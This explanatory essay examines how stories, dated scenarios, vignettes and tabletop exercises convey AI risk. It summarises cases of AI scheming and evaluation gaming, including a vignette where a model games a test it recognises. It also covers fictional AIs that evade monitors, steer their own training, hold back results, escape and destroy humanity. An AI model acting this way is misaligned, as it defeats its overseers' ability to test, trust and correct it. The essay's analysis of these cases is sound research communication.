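# Stories, scenarios and role-play as ways to explain AI risk

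## The kinds of story used to explain AI risk, and what they are for

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence explain them through stories as well as research papers and official assessments. These stories include novels and films, short invented episodes, accounts of the coming years that give dates for events, exercises in which officials act out a crisis, and cases that teachers set for discussion. Many concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Neither has happened, so anyone who wants to show an example has to invent one.

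Many of the stories also involve misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. To threaten human control, a misaligned system would also need to be able to evade oversight, and the threat would depend heavily on where people had deployed it. A system with access to a power grid or cloud computing could do things that a customer service chatbot could not.

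### One risk, told five ways

Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that a system might hide its misalignment while its developers test it. Performing well in training may be a good way for a system to gain power later. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to perform well, whereas the goals that produce good performance without this plan are much more specific. Training might therefore produce a power-seeking goal, and tests might miss it because the system would pretend to be aligned. Carlsmith puts the probability of this at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that understands its own situation.

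An invented vignette about the same danger might read like this. Ruth Keane has forty transcripts to check before lunch. In the thirty-first, the model has written in its working notes that the question looks like a test and that it should give the answer the testers want. The answer is perfect, so she marks it as a pass, and in March a hospital group puts the model in charge of its drug orders.

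A dated scenario covers more of the world and follows fewer people. One might begin in February 2028, when a developer's new model passes every safety test. By June the developer runs thousands of copies as research staff, and by October those copies have written most of the training code for the next model, including the part that shapes its goals. In January 2029, after the next model has gone to customers, engineers discover that this part of the code was altered.

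Nobody in a tabletop exercise knows how it will end. For example, six people might play a company's chief executive, its head of safety, a minister and other roles. The facilitator hands them a card on which outside testers report that the model passed, but that it commented on being tested in a third of the tests. The launch is in nine days, and the players have twenty minutes to agree what to do before they get a second card.

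A teacher can work from a real case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator could not rely on the results. The teacher can give students these facts and ask whether the company should release the model and what further test would help it decide.

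### What each form commits its author to

Carlsmith's version is an argument rather than a story, so a reader who disagrees can say which premise fails. Carlsmith even offers some grounds for objecting. A scheming system would have to spend effort on extra reasoning about its long-term plan, which might hurt its performance, so training would tend to weed it out. Ruth Keane's story has no premise to reject and leaves no room for that objection.

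A narrative is an account of connected events that happen to particular people or agents, whether true or invented. A fiction is a narrative that its author has invented and presents as invented. The evaluator's refusal is a narrative but not a fiction. The same is true of the anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects researchers' accounts of AI systems that behaved in ways nobody expected. A vignette is a very short story, usually a few paragraphs long, that researchers write for an experiment. They can change one detail, such as whether the victim has a name, and keep the rest the same.

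A scenario describes, step by step, one way the future could go, though its author need not expect it to happen. A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or a date attached, so that someone can score it later. Scoring takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about a quarter of the events they give a 25% chance happen. Carlsmith's 25% looks like a forecast, but it would be hard to score because it concerns systems whose nature tests may not reveal.

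The *International AI Safety Report* separates scenarios from forecasts. It includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stalled progress to AI systems comparable to human remote workers. The OECD considers all four plausible and gives none a probability. The report's probabilities come from separate studies. In one, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that the next few years would compress six years' worth of AI progress into two, while superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats scenario building and risk estimation as the two core parts of one job, though researchers often do them separately.

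Some authors deliberately combine scenarios with forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call their dated account a "scenario forecast" and give predictive accuracy as its goal, although 2027 was only the year they thought most likely and their median estimates were later. Unless authors state which claims they want scored, this label leaves readers unsure whether to check the dates or only whether each step follows from the last. The distinction between scenarios and fiction is just as unclear. According to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, is developing detailed scenario maps that it intends to give to artists to turn into stories.

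A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which participants play decision-makers and respond to events. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes small groups working against the clock through situations that are hard to reproduce in a classroom, such as disasters and cyberattacks. Role-play is a broader term for any activity in which people take on roles and act accordingly. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) presents an early form of the game Intelligence Rising, in which players negotiate and act publicly or secretly to advance their characters' goals, and a facilitator tells them what happens as a result. Those players write much of the story themselves, whereas in a game with a fixed stack of cards, the designers have written most of it beforehand and the players make the decisions.

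### Four aims

Some stories about AI risk are meant to inform people, that is, to leave them with more accurate beliefs. *AI Finds A Way* collects anecdotes to inform scientists, the public and regulators, and an earlier collection of the same kind has appeared on the syllabus of an AI safety course at UC Berkeley. Fiction can also aim to inform. *AI fables*, a fiction project, lists story ideas that include arms races with outcomes no one wanted and deceptive alignment, which is the danger in Ruth Keane's transcripts.

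Persuading people means moving them towards a belief, a level of concern or a policy that the author has already chosen. The advice in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* is openly about persuasion. In the study behind that advice, the most compelling narrative was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was also the only invented narrative, and the others came from news reports.

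Some authors write stories or run games to improve their own thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out a full scenario made them notice questions they had missed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that running games made the uncertainty of the problem more visceral to the facilitators. These self-reports are weak evidence, but the aim is modest, since it doesn't require readers to learn anything.

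The remaining aim is to train people to make decisions. Avin and colleagues built their game partly to prepare AI developers and policy professionals for choices they may face. Such training needs its own method of assessment, and *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes one. Participants in a tabletop exercise about a disinformation campaign would list alternative explanations at every stage, state how confident they are and say what evidence would change their assessment. Assessors would then judge participants' reasoning and calibration as well as their decisions.

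A story can achieve one of these aims while failing at another, as when it raises concern but doesn't improve understanding, or even reduces it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, covers experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks and blackmailed people. Many of these results come from staged conditions, in which researchers gave a model a goal and then introduced a threat of shutdown or an opportunity to evade oversight. CSIS calls the findings "easy to misread" as evidence that today's systems are evil or plotting against humans. A storyteller who leaves out the staging gets a better story and frightens the audience more, but teaches them something false. If a survey asked only how worried people felt, the story would appear successful.

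A story can also make a risk feel personal without leading people to connect it with any policy. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to write imagined futures about their own lives, so that distant policy risks would feel near. Drawing on earlier research, the paper cautions that a story confined to one person's experience may leave attitudes towards the wider system unchanged.

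A game can also be useful without being a good forecast. One of Avin and colleagues' sessions ended in an imagined 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. Nobody should treat that outcome as a forecast, but the session may still have taught its players a good deal about bargaining. Commercial fiction is also shaped by its writers' need to earn a living, which is separate from the four aims. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, sees no reason to expect that what entertains an audience will also guide it. Some entertaining works do both, such as the video game *Universal Paperclips*, which lets players live through a thought experiment about a highly intelligent system with a foolish goal.

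### Technical and non-technical audiences

Researchers, engineers and students of the field mostly need a story to show a mechanism. They want to know what in the training produced the behaviour, which test missed it and what would have caught it. The 2028 scenario is nearly useless to an engineer as it stands, because it doesn't explain how copies of a model could alter training code without anyone noticing. These readers also need fine-grained detail. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), for example, researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute separately measure how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is in a test, and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. A model could be able to tell the difference and never mention it. Ruth Keane would then have found nothing in the notes, and a story written for engineers ought to cover that case.

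The public, legislators and officials need less detail about the mechanism and more about whom the danger would harm, how likely it is, how anyone knows, and what a person in their position could do. Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. A story is of little use to a minister if it reaches catastrophe without showing any point at which a minister could have acted. These readers also find it harder to spot an impossible step, so the author needs to mark which parts are documented and which are invented.

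*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which discusses structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe for a particular use, suggests that technical reviewers, regulators and the public may each need a different form of communication. This is partly because framing changes how a risk feels: a 90% chance that nothing happens can seem safer than a 10% chance that something does. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), which presents a tool for explaining AI risks to ordinary people, reports that it was a significant challenge to reach even people with a strong interest in technology. Mistakes in explaining AI risk may have serious consequences if *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is right that narratives about it constrain what governments decide and do.

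### How to read the evidence

The cleanest way to test whether a story did what its author wanted is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people either to read the story or to join a control group that does not. With enough people, the groups will have about the same mix of anxious, well-informed and bored people, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the story. To find out what the story form adds, researchers can give the control group the same facts as plain explanation. If the control group reads nothing, the experiment can show only that reading something about AI risk has an effect.

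A seven-point scale of concern and a hundred-point scale of support for a law do not compare directly. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread:

$$\text{effect in SD} = \frac{\text{average of story readers} - \text{average of control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the standard deviation (SD) on the concern scale is 1.5 points and story readers average 0.3 points higher than the control group, the effect is 0.2 SD. Researchers usually call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD puts the average story reader above about 58% of the control group, and an effect of 0.5 SD puts them above about 69%. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Few experiments have tested stories about AI risk directly, so much of the best evidence comes from other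 subjects, and how far it applies to AI risk is a separate judgement.

A pre-post study measures the same people before and after an intervention, often with no comparison group. If concern rises over an eight-week course, the cause may be the course, a month of frightening news, or a questionnaire that made people start thinking about AI.

Participants may also change their answers to match what they think the researchers hope to find, which is called a demand effect. The questionnaires in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) show how easily this could happen. Beforehand, participants rated the statement that stories help with reasoning about complex technology. Afterwards, they rated whether the story had helped them anticipate ethical and social risks. Most people can tell which answer the researchers would prefer, and some will give it.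 Random assignment does not fully solve this problem, because people who have just read an alarming story can guess the researchers' hopes more easily than people who have read about something else. Demand effects are less of a problem for questions with right answers. A participant who wants to be helpful can claim to understand hidden misalignment, but one who doesn't understand it will find it much harder to explain why passing a test does not rule it out.

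## The case for stories that make the danger felt

People who warn that AI could end human control of the future have no witness to the harm, whereas a campaigner against drink-driving can ask a bereaved parent to speak. It is also hard to picture what would cause this loss of control, and some of the field's own illustrations barely help. One asks the listener to imagine telling an AI to copy a strawberry so exactly that the two match cell for cell, and few people can see unaided how that could lead to a catastrophe.

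Communicators answer that a story can supply a cause, a sequence of events and a person. The writer has to decide what the system did first, what it did next, and why nobody stopped it. A reader who has followed that sequence knows at least what kind of event the experts are arguing about, and can ask where it might have gone differently. Abstract explanations also leave people with the picture of AI catastrophe they already have, which for many involves killer robots, and they will probably keep it until someone offers a better one.

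That is a good reason to use stories to get attention and start an explanation. Whether stories also change beliefs depends on how they affect readers, and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms.

### Absorption and doubt

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a melding of attention, imagery and feeling, during which readers lose track of some of what they know about the real world. They measured it with fifteen questions, such as whether the reader's mind had wandered. If the theory is right, more absorbed readers should move further towards the beliefs a story implies, and anything that reduces absorption should weaken the effect.

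In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabbed a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Students who were more absorbed in the story thought such stabbings were more frequent, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. This is a correlation, and people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those earlier beliefs did not predict absorption.

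Their fourth experiment is a better test because they changed readers' absorption directly. Students read a story about a boy and his dog on an island of ice, some normally and others while hunting for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's view of loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86 and the word-hunters 4.65. People who had not read the story averaged 4.50, so hunting for words cut the story's apparent effect by more than half. The evidence is limited, however, because most of the comparison group answered the questions at the end of an unrelated study. Also, when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short memory test, the difference between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically significant, although the memory scores did not predict beliefs.

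The theory would be less plausible if a gripping and a dull telling of the same events changed beliefs equally, or if researchers made people less absorbed in a story and their beliefs still changed just as much.

Green and Brock found that labeling a story as fact or fiction made no difference to how absorbed readers were and almost no difference to their beliefs, which is probably their most important result for writers of AI fiction. Some students read the mall story laid out like a newspaper report, while others read it as a short story from a literary magazine, with a notice that any resemblance to real people was coincidental. In the one exception, students who correctly remembered reading fiction estimated more violence than those who correctly remembered reading fact. The result helps communicators, who have no real case of extinction to report, but it also means they can't count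 on a fiction label to stop readers from mistaking a plot device for a fact.

How absorbed readers become in a story seems to depend partly on what they already know or have experienced. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds* (2004), 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion. Those with some knowledge or experience of the story's themes were more absorbed, and the more absorbed readers found the story more realistic. Hardly anyone has worked in an AI laboratory, so a story set in one is at a disadvantage.

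Green and Brock also suggest that absorption might persuade because absorbed readers argue back less. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and have to make an effort to disbelieve it. A reader who is anxious to learn what happens to Katie is unlikely to stop and dispute a premise. If this explanation is right, absorbed readers should raise fewer objections while reading, and the drop in objections should account for the change in belief.

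Only the first prediction has much support. In an experiment with 69 students, Green and Brock asked readers to circle anything in the story that rang false, and the more absorbed readers circled less. When they asked students to list their thoughts about the mall story, the students gave reactions such as "Horrifying" and almost no arguments. But the same pattern would appear if readers became absorbed because they found the story convincing. Green and Brock leave open whether beliefs changed because readers had fewer doubts or because they liked the characters. In a review of the later research, Green and Appel (2024) still say that absorption *may* reduce resistance. If researchers made readers stop after every page to write down objections, and their beliefs still changed as much as those of uninterrupted readers, that would be evidence against this explanation.

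This mechanism should make an honest communicator uncomfortable, because it would work just as well for a false story. Green and Brock cite earlier research in which people who read a piece of fiction seemed to absorb its claim that mental illness is contagious.

### Someone else, or oneself

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to a statistic about many. If people responded just as strongly to numbers as to a person in otherwise matched accounts of the same harm, that would be evidence against the effect. The study behind the advice to be vivid found that, for several AI harms, people were more concerned when an account featured a victim than when it gave numbers.

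This effect is hard to use for extinction, because eight billion deaths are a statistic and any individual victim has to be invented. A writer who relies on the effect will also drift towards smaller harms, such as a faked video or a chatbot that gives a teenager terrible advice, because those can happen to one person. Readers may then worry about AI in general without learning anything about loss of control.

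A communicator might instead make the reader the victim. This could increase psychological closeness, which is how near and personally relevant a risk feels, and people are predicted to support more action against a risk that feels closer. A rise in closeness with no change in support would count against that prediction, and something like that has happened.

*The As-If Machine* reports two randomised experiments with the system that helps people write futures about their own lives. The first concerned cuts to American science funding and had 1,007 participants. Some used the system to write about waiting fourteen months to see a specialist, some read an expert-written vignette about a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy, and the rest used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment used the same design with 894 people and concerned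 a cyberattack on satellites. The figures show the personalised story's advantage over each alternative, in standard deviations.

| | Closeness, against the vignette | Closeness, against irrelevant writing | Policy support, against the vignette | Policy support, against irrelevant writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

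The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but moved policy support substantially only for satellites. Subtracting one column from another gives a rough estimate of the ordinary vignettes' effects compared with irrelevant writing. The vignettes made the issue feel closer by about 0.4 to 0.5 SD, but the girl's story seems to have added nothing to support for science funding, and the satellite vignette added only about 0.1 SD to support for satellite security. The researchers did not report a test of this comparison, so it deserves some caution. Most communicators about AI risk produce fixed stories like the vignettes, and this evidence suggests that a fixed story can make a danger feel closer without adding much support for action.

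In the same experiments, closeness accounted for most of the statistical link between the personalised stories and policy support, and absorption on its own accounted for almost none. Nobody randomised closeness, however, so something else about the participants might explain both their closeness and their attitudes. The effects were also larger among people who knew little about the topic. Their support for science funding rose by 0.32 SD relative to the vignette, while support among people who knew more hardly changed. If AI risk is similar, stories will have the largest effect on people who have barely thought about it, who are also the least able to tell which parts a writer made up.

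### Three works and what they invent

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, depicts a hard takeoff, in which an AI system goes from unremarkable to uncontrollable in days. Gwern's stated aim is to imagine a takeoff that relies only on known kinds of neural networks and known effects of making them larger. In the story, a tired researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an overnight training run and goes out to San Francisco's bars. The run produces a system, HQU, that learns to earn reward on a huge variety of tasks. HQU eventually models itself as an agent whose reward is a piece of software it could seize.

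HQU's training data includes old internet writing about an evil AI called Clippy that turns on its makers. HQU is very good at predicting text, and it detects that Clippy's situation matches its own. It assigns a probability of about 0.001% to being Clippy. Clippy's reward would be so large that even this tiny chance begins to influence HQU's choices, and each Clippy-like choice is then further evidence that it is Clippy. HQU breaks into a badly written website, copies itself out, steals cryptocurrency to rent computers, infects about a billion devices, and destroys humanity within about a month.

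The story contains several technical claims that don't depend on its plot. One is that a system trained to maximise a reward may prefer to seize the reward, even when it knows that its makers intended something else. Another is that a system can pick up a role from stories in its training data. The story also includes a claim about regulation. An invented treaty, the Taipei Entente, requires companies to report training runs above a certain amount of computing, but the researcher's run stays under the threshold, so nobody looks at it. A government system called LevAIthan has serious safeguards, with humans auditing its reasoning. It works out that somebody should "push the big red button", but its overseers decide to run it again to make sure, and Clippy destroys it first.

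Gwern invented the companies, the treaty and the systems, but the bug in the Linux operating system that lets Clippy spread matches Dirty Pipe, a real flaw that became public in March 2022. Gwern also invented the event the story depends on, in which one run succeeds when most runs of the same kind fail. The story gives several possible reasons for this, each introduced with "perhaps", and the narrator admits that HQU "had a bit of luck". The alarms then fail to go off when fifty terabytes of data leave the building. A reader can reasonably conclude that each step is possible, but the story isn't evidence of how likely the whole chain is, and it isn't presented as such.

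The story has almost no identifiable victim. The reader gets to know only one human, the researcher, who has no name and appears mostly in brackets, oversleeping or losing his temper on social media. He is funny and easy to recognise, which may help readers become absorbed in the story, but they are unlikely to grieve for him.

The web page also addresses the worry about suppressed doubt, ingeniously, by hiding its links until the reader reaches the end. Someone who took the jargon for nonsense can then go back and find the research papers behind it. This invites readers to argue with the story after it has absorbed them. But it depends on people reading a long story twice, and one participant in the design discussion guessed that ten people would skim it for every one who read it twice. The links can also mislead. A technically minded commenter objected that some of the papers, such as the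 one behind HQU's sudden "grokking" of its tasks, don't explain the events Gwern attached them to.

*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that the Future of Life Institute made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about autonomous weapons whose AI isn't misaligned. An executive on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. Russell says at the end that the film shows what would result from combining and miniaturising technologies that already exist.

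This technical claim is far narrower than Gwern's and much easier to check, since an engineer can ask about batteries, cameras and explosives one at a time. The filmmakers invented the company, the launch event and the massacres. They also assumed that defences would fail, and most of the fear comes from that assumption. The film focuses heavily on people, including a mother and her student son, so it relies on the identifiable victim effect in a way that Gwern's story does not. Viewers can come away with a clear policy request, a ban on such weapons.

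Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superhuman AI, put a long story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The fictional company Galvanic trains a model called Sable and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips to work on mathematical problems. Sable has long-term memory, improves as more machines run it in parallel, and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers that humans can't read. Galvanic has trained it not to escape, using methods that worked on earlier models. But Sable thinks for so long that its thoughts drift into new forms, and the safeguard meant to raise an alarm doesn't recognise them. Sable also knows that Galvanic will adjust it according to its answers, so it arranges its thinking to make the adjustment strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It holds back a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved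 problem, because the solution would attract attention. Later it breaks into Galvanic to tamper with a smaller model and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic follows.

The main technical claim is that a safeguard which passes every test on today's models may fail on a model that reasons differently. A second claim is that a system which understands its own training may be able to steer it. Both claims could be true even if nothing like Sable ever existed.

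On the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, and picked the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They call the ending their best guess at what is physically possible. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the same site, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and that superintelligence would have followed easily. Readers would have found that harder to believe, so they slowed the story down. That choice makes sense if readers who find a story realistic also tend to be more absorbed in it, but it means the story's pace shouldn't be taken as the pace Yudkowsky and Soares expect. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a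 critique of the book, objects that Sable's story takes up one of the book's three parts, where a reader might have expected evidence.

A video retelling of Sable gives some idea of which of the story's invented details matter. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how the YouTube channel fitted the story and the book's main arguments into forty minutes. The producers dropped Sable's unreadable reasoning and its single mind spread over hundreds of thousands of chips, because today's leading models have neither. Their Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. They wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major design breakthrough.

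This is a useful exercise, and more storytellers should try it. If an author can swap out a plot device and still reach the ending, the argument never depended on that device. A sceptic may reply that if any route leads to the same ending, the author fixed the ending in advance. To answer that, the author needs evidence for the remaining steps. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the video's companion page, lists research on models that resist shutdown, notice when they are being tested or scheme against their developers. That research supports parts of the story but doesn't show that they combine into a pandemic.

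### Audiences, and the communicators' own limit

Videos that tell a story can reach far more people than a technical report. AI in Context's 2025 video about *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has drawn millions of views on YouTube. That is an achievement for a communicator who thinks most people have never heard the argument.

However, a view only records that somebody started a video. It doesn't show whether they were still watching when the presenter explained why a model might hide its goals, or whether they believed the explanation. People also choose what to watch, so enthusiastic comments may come mostly from people who were already worried. View counts can be used to calculate the cost per viewer, but measuring the video's effect on those viewers would take a control group.

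Even a measurable rise in concern might not be good. The researchers who advise communicators to make AI risk vivid write that this can "go too far", and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power. They add that they are not judging whether more concern is good. A commenter on their advice took a stricter view, which seems right, that concern may be a reasonable proxy when people have understood something true about the world but is otherwise a poor target. The same commenter defended the strawberry example, which its author had used deep in a conversation about a technical problem to show how hard the problem is, not to raise concern. A scarier example might have raised more concern in a survey but taught the listener nothing about the problem.

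## The case for writing out the future in detail

People who write long, dated scenarios about AI care about the effect on readers, but they think a scenario should inform its author first. Someone can believe for years that AI companies will race each other and neglect safety without ever deciding which company is ahead, by how many months, or what the American government does when it finds out. An author who has to write down what happens next March must answer these questions or notice that they can't.

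The practice is much older than the worry about AI. Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked closely with the military. In the 1950s he brought the word "scenario" from film into military planning, and wrote out, step by step, how a nuclear war between the superpowers might begin and continue. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote several futures for its managers. In one, oil-producing countries forced up the price, so the managers had already thought about a price shock when one came in 1973.

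Many organisations still write several contrasting futures. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each future and see how it fares. Having several futures also makes planners less likely to get attached to one. Brookings (2020) warns that planning from a single scenario makes anchoring more likely, in which a first estimate shapes every later one and nobody rechecks it. The best-known AI scenarios run that risk because they follow one path, or one path with a fork, in far more detail than a planning office would use.

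### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, proposed an event where people would write plausible histories of the future and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's. A critic might ask whether the American government would have stepped in by then, or how twenty nations came to promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on to 2026. He objected that most stories are written backwards by an author who already knows the ending, whereas real events don't happen in order to prove a point. Writing forwards partly answers sceptics who suspect that the author of a story like Sable's fixed the ending in advance. But an author who expects a catastrophe can still choose, at each step, whatever leads towards one.

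He found the writing hard. He had to invent many details and keep asking whether each would really happen, which made it painfully obvious how little he knew. Sometimes he kept a development he thought implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write a trajectory with GDP figures for every year. Shlegeris said he couldn't write even one consistent version, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff. Both men had thought about the subject a great deal, but they found gaps in their thinking when they tried, or imagined trying, to describe each year.

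The detail also gave other people something to correct. Kokotajlo had written that most Americans got their news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit, which made AI propaganda on those sites very powerful. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out that many Americans over forty got their news from television, radio and print, and Kokotajlo added her objection to the text. If he had written only that AI would make propaganda worse, she would have had nothing to check.

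*What 2026 looks like* has held up well in several respects. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described popular but erratic chatbots, American restrictions on chip exports, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI systems that write notes to themselves while working through a problem. But he also described Kamala Harris winning the 2024 election and enthusiasm for AI fading that year. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that someone who missed the publication date could mistake it for a somewhat garbled history of the years since. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published it. The job limited what he could say in public, so he had to postpone the sequel he had promised until he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit.

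### Making *AI 2027*

That sequel became *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues again wrote forwards, one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and stopping when they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and the one they reached was a disaster. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises and revised it several times.

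The fork shows which decision the authors think matters most. According to Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the branches differ largely in whether humans can read what the AI systems are thinking. In the disastrous branch, the systems stop reasoning in English and exchange streams of numbers, which makes them more capable but leaves researchers unable to check whether they are plotting. In the other branch, companies accept weaker performance and keep the reasoning in English. The two branches resemble an experiment that changes only one choice, but the authors invented the outcomes.

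About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario. Players begin in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, this is the last period in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because afterwards governments might consider extreme moves. This caveat matters because the later chapters give months and figures in the same confident tone as the earlier ones.

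More than 100 people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, and the published acknowledgements include supporters and critics. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, recommended the scenario. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is sceptical about current AI, is also listed, but according to Antena 3, a Romanian news channel, he has dismissed it as fiction. *AI 2027* also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario.

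Alexander rewrote his colleagues' material to make it engaging, but he didn't produce the forecasts. His colleagues joke that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs. If a reader finds the story gripping, that is mostly because of his writing and doesn't show how strong the forecasts are.

The arguments for the forecasts are in research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, the goals AI systems might have, and security. Alexander complains that many readers missed these supplements, which turn a good story into a contribution to the debate. The takeoff supplement, for example, supports the part of the story in which AI systems take over AI research and, within about a year, far surpass humans. A sceptic can object that researchers need chips to run experiments, so extra intelligence won't help much if the supply of chips stays the same. The authors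 tried to list ways better researchers could get more out of the same chips. They also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The authors then assumed that each small gain would speed up the search for the next one.

The researchers' guesses are thin evidence for a year-long takeoff, since none of them had experienced the situation they were asked about. But a sceptic who reads them can at least see which premise to dispute. Someone who had read only the story would know that research sped up enormously, but would have to take the reason on trust.

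### Its readers in Washington

In her introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez says that over a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks, and that its readers included the American vice-president, JD Vance. The evidence about Vance is good but slightly indirect. In May 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by a previous guest on Douthat's programme. He didn't give its title, but earlier that month Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, had questioned Kokotajlo about his forecast for 2027. The Irish Examiner reported that Vance "appeared to reference" *AI 2027*, while Axios' *First look* (2026) states without qualification that he read it.

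It is less clear what Vance took from *AI 2027*. He made his remark in a discussion of the AI race between the United States and China. The scenario contains a warning about losing control of AI, but also a vivid account of a Chinese company two months behind an American one, and a reader could finish it convinced that America should speed up. Alexander saw this danger. One of his conclusions from working on the scenario was that once AI systems become good at hacking, governments will be less willing to pause, for fear that China's automated hackers will get ahead.

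Other uptake in policy circles is easier to establish, though more modest. Congressional staffers have taken part in the AI Futures Project's exercises, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, consulted existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, when developing its own scenarios for advanced AI. These people did more than read the scenario; they used it. But none of this shows that it changed a government decision.

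### A recommendation written as a story

The success of *AI 2027* encouraged its team to write another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Companies would otherwise have built it in about 2030. Under the deal, they make their research public, keep their chips where both governments can inspect them, and hold off on building superintelligence until 2040.

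Unlike *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The group doesn't expect governments to adopt the plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America makes good choices in the scenario because the group decided it would, while every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat.

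*AI 2040* is very hard to score because most of its predictions depend on a deal between the two countries that it treats as unlikely. If they never sign one, the scenario won't have been wrong about anything important. If they do, events could test its estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, or its claim that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

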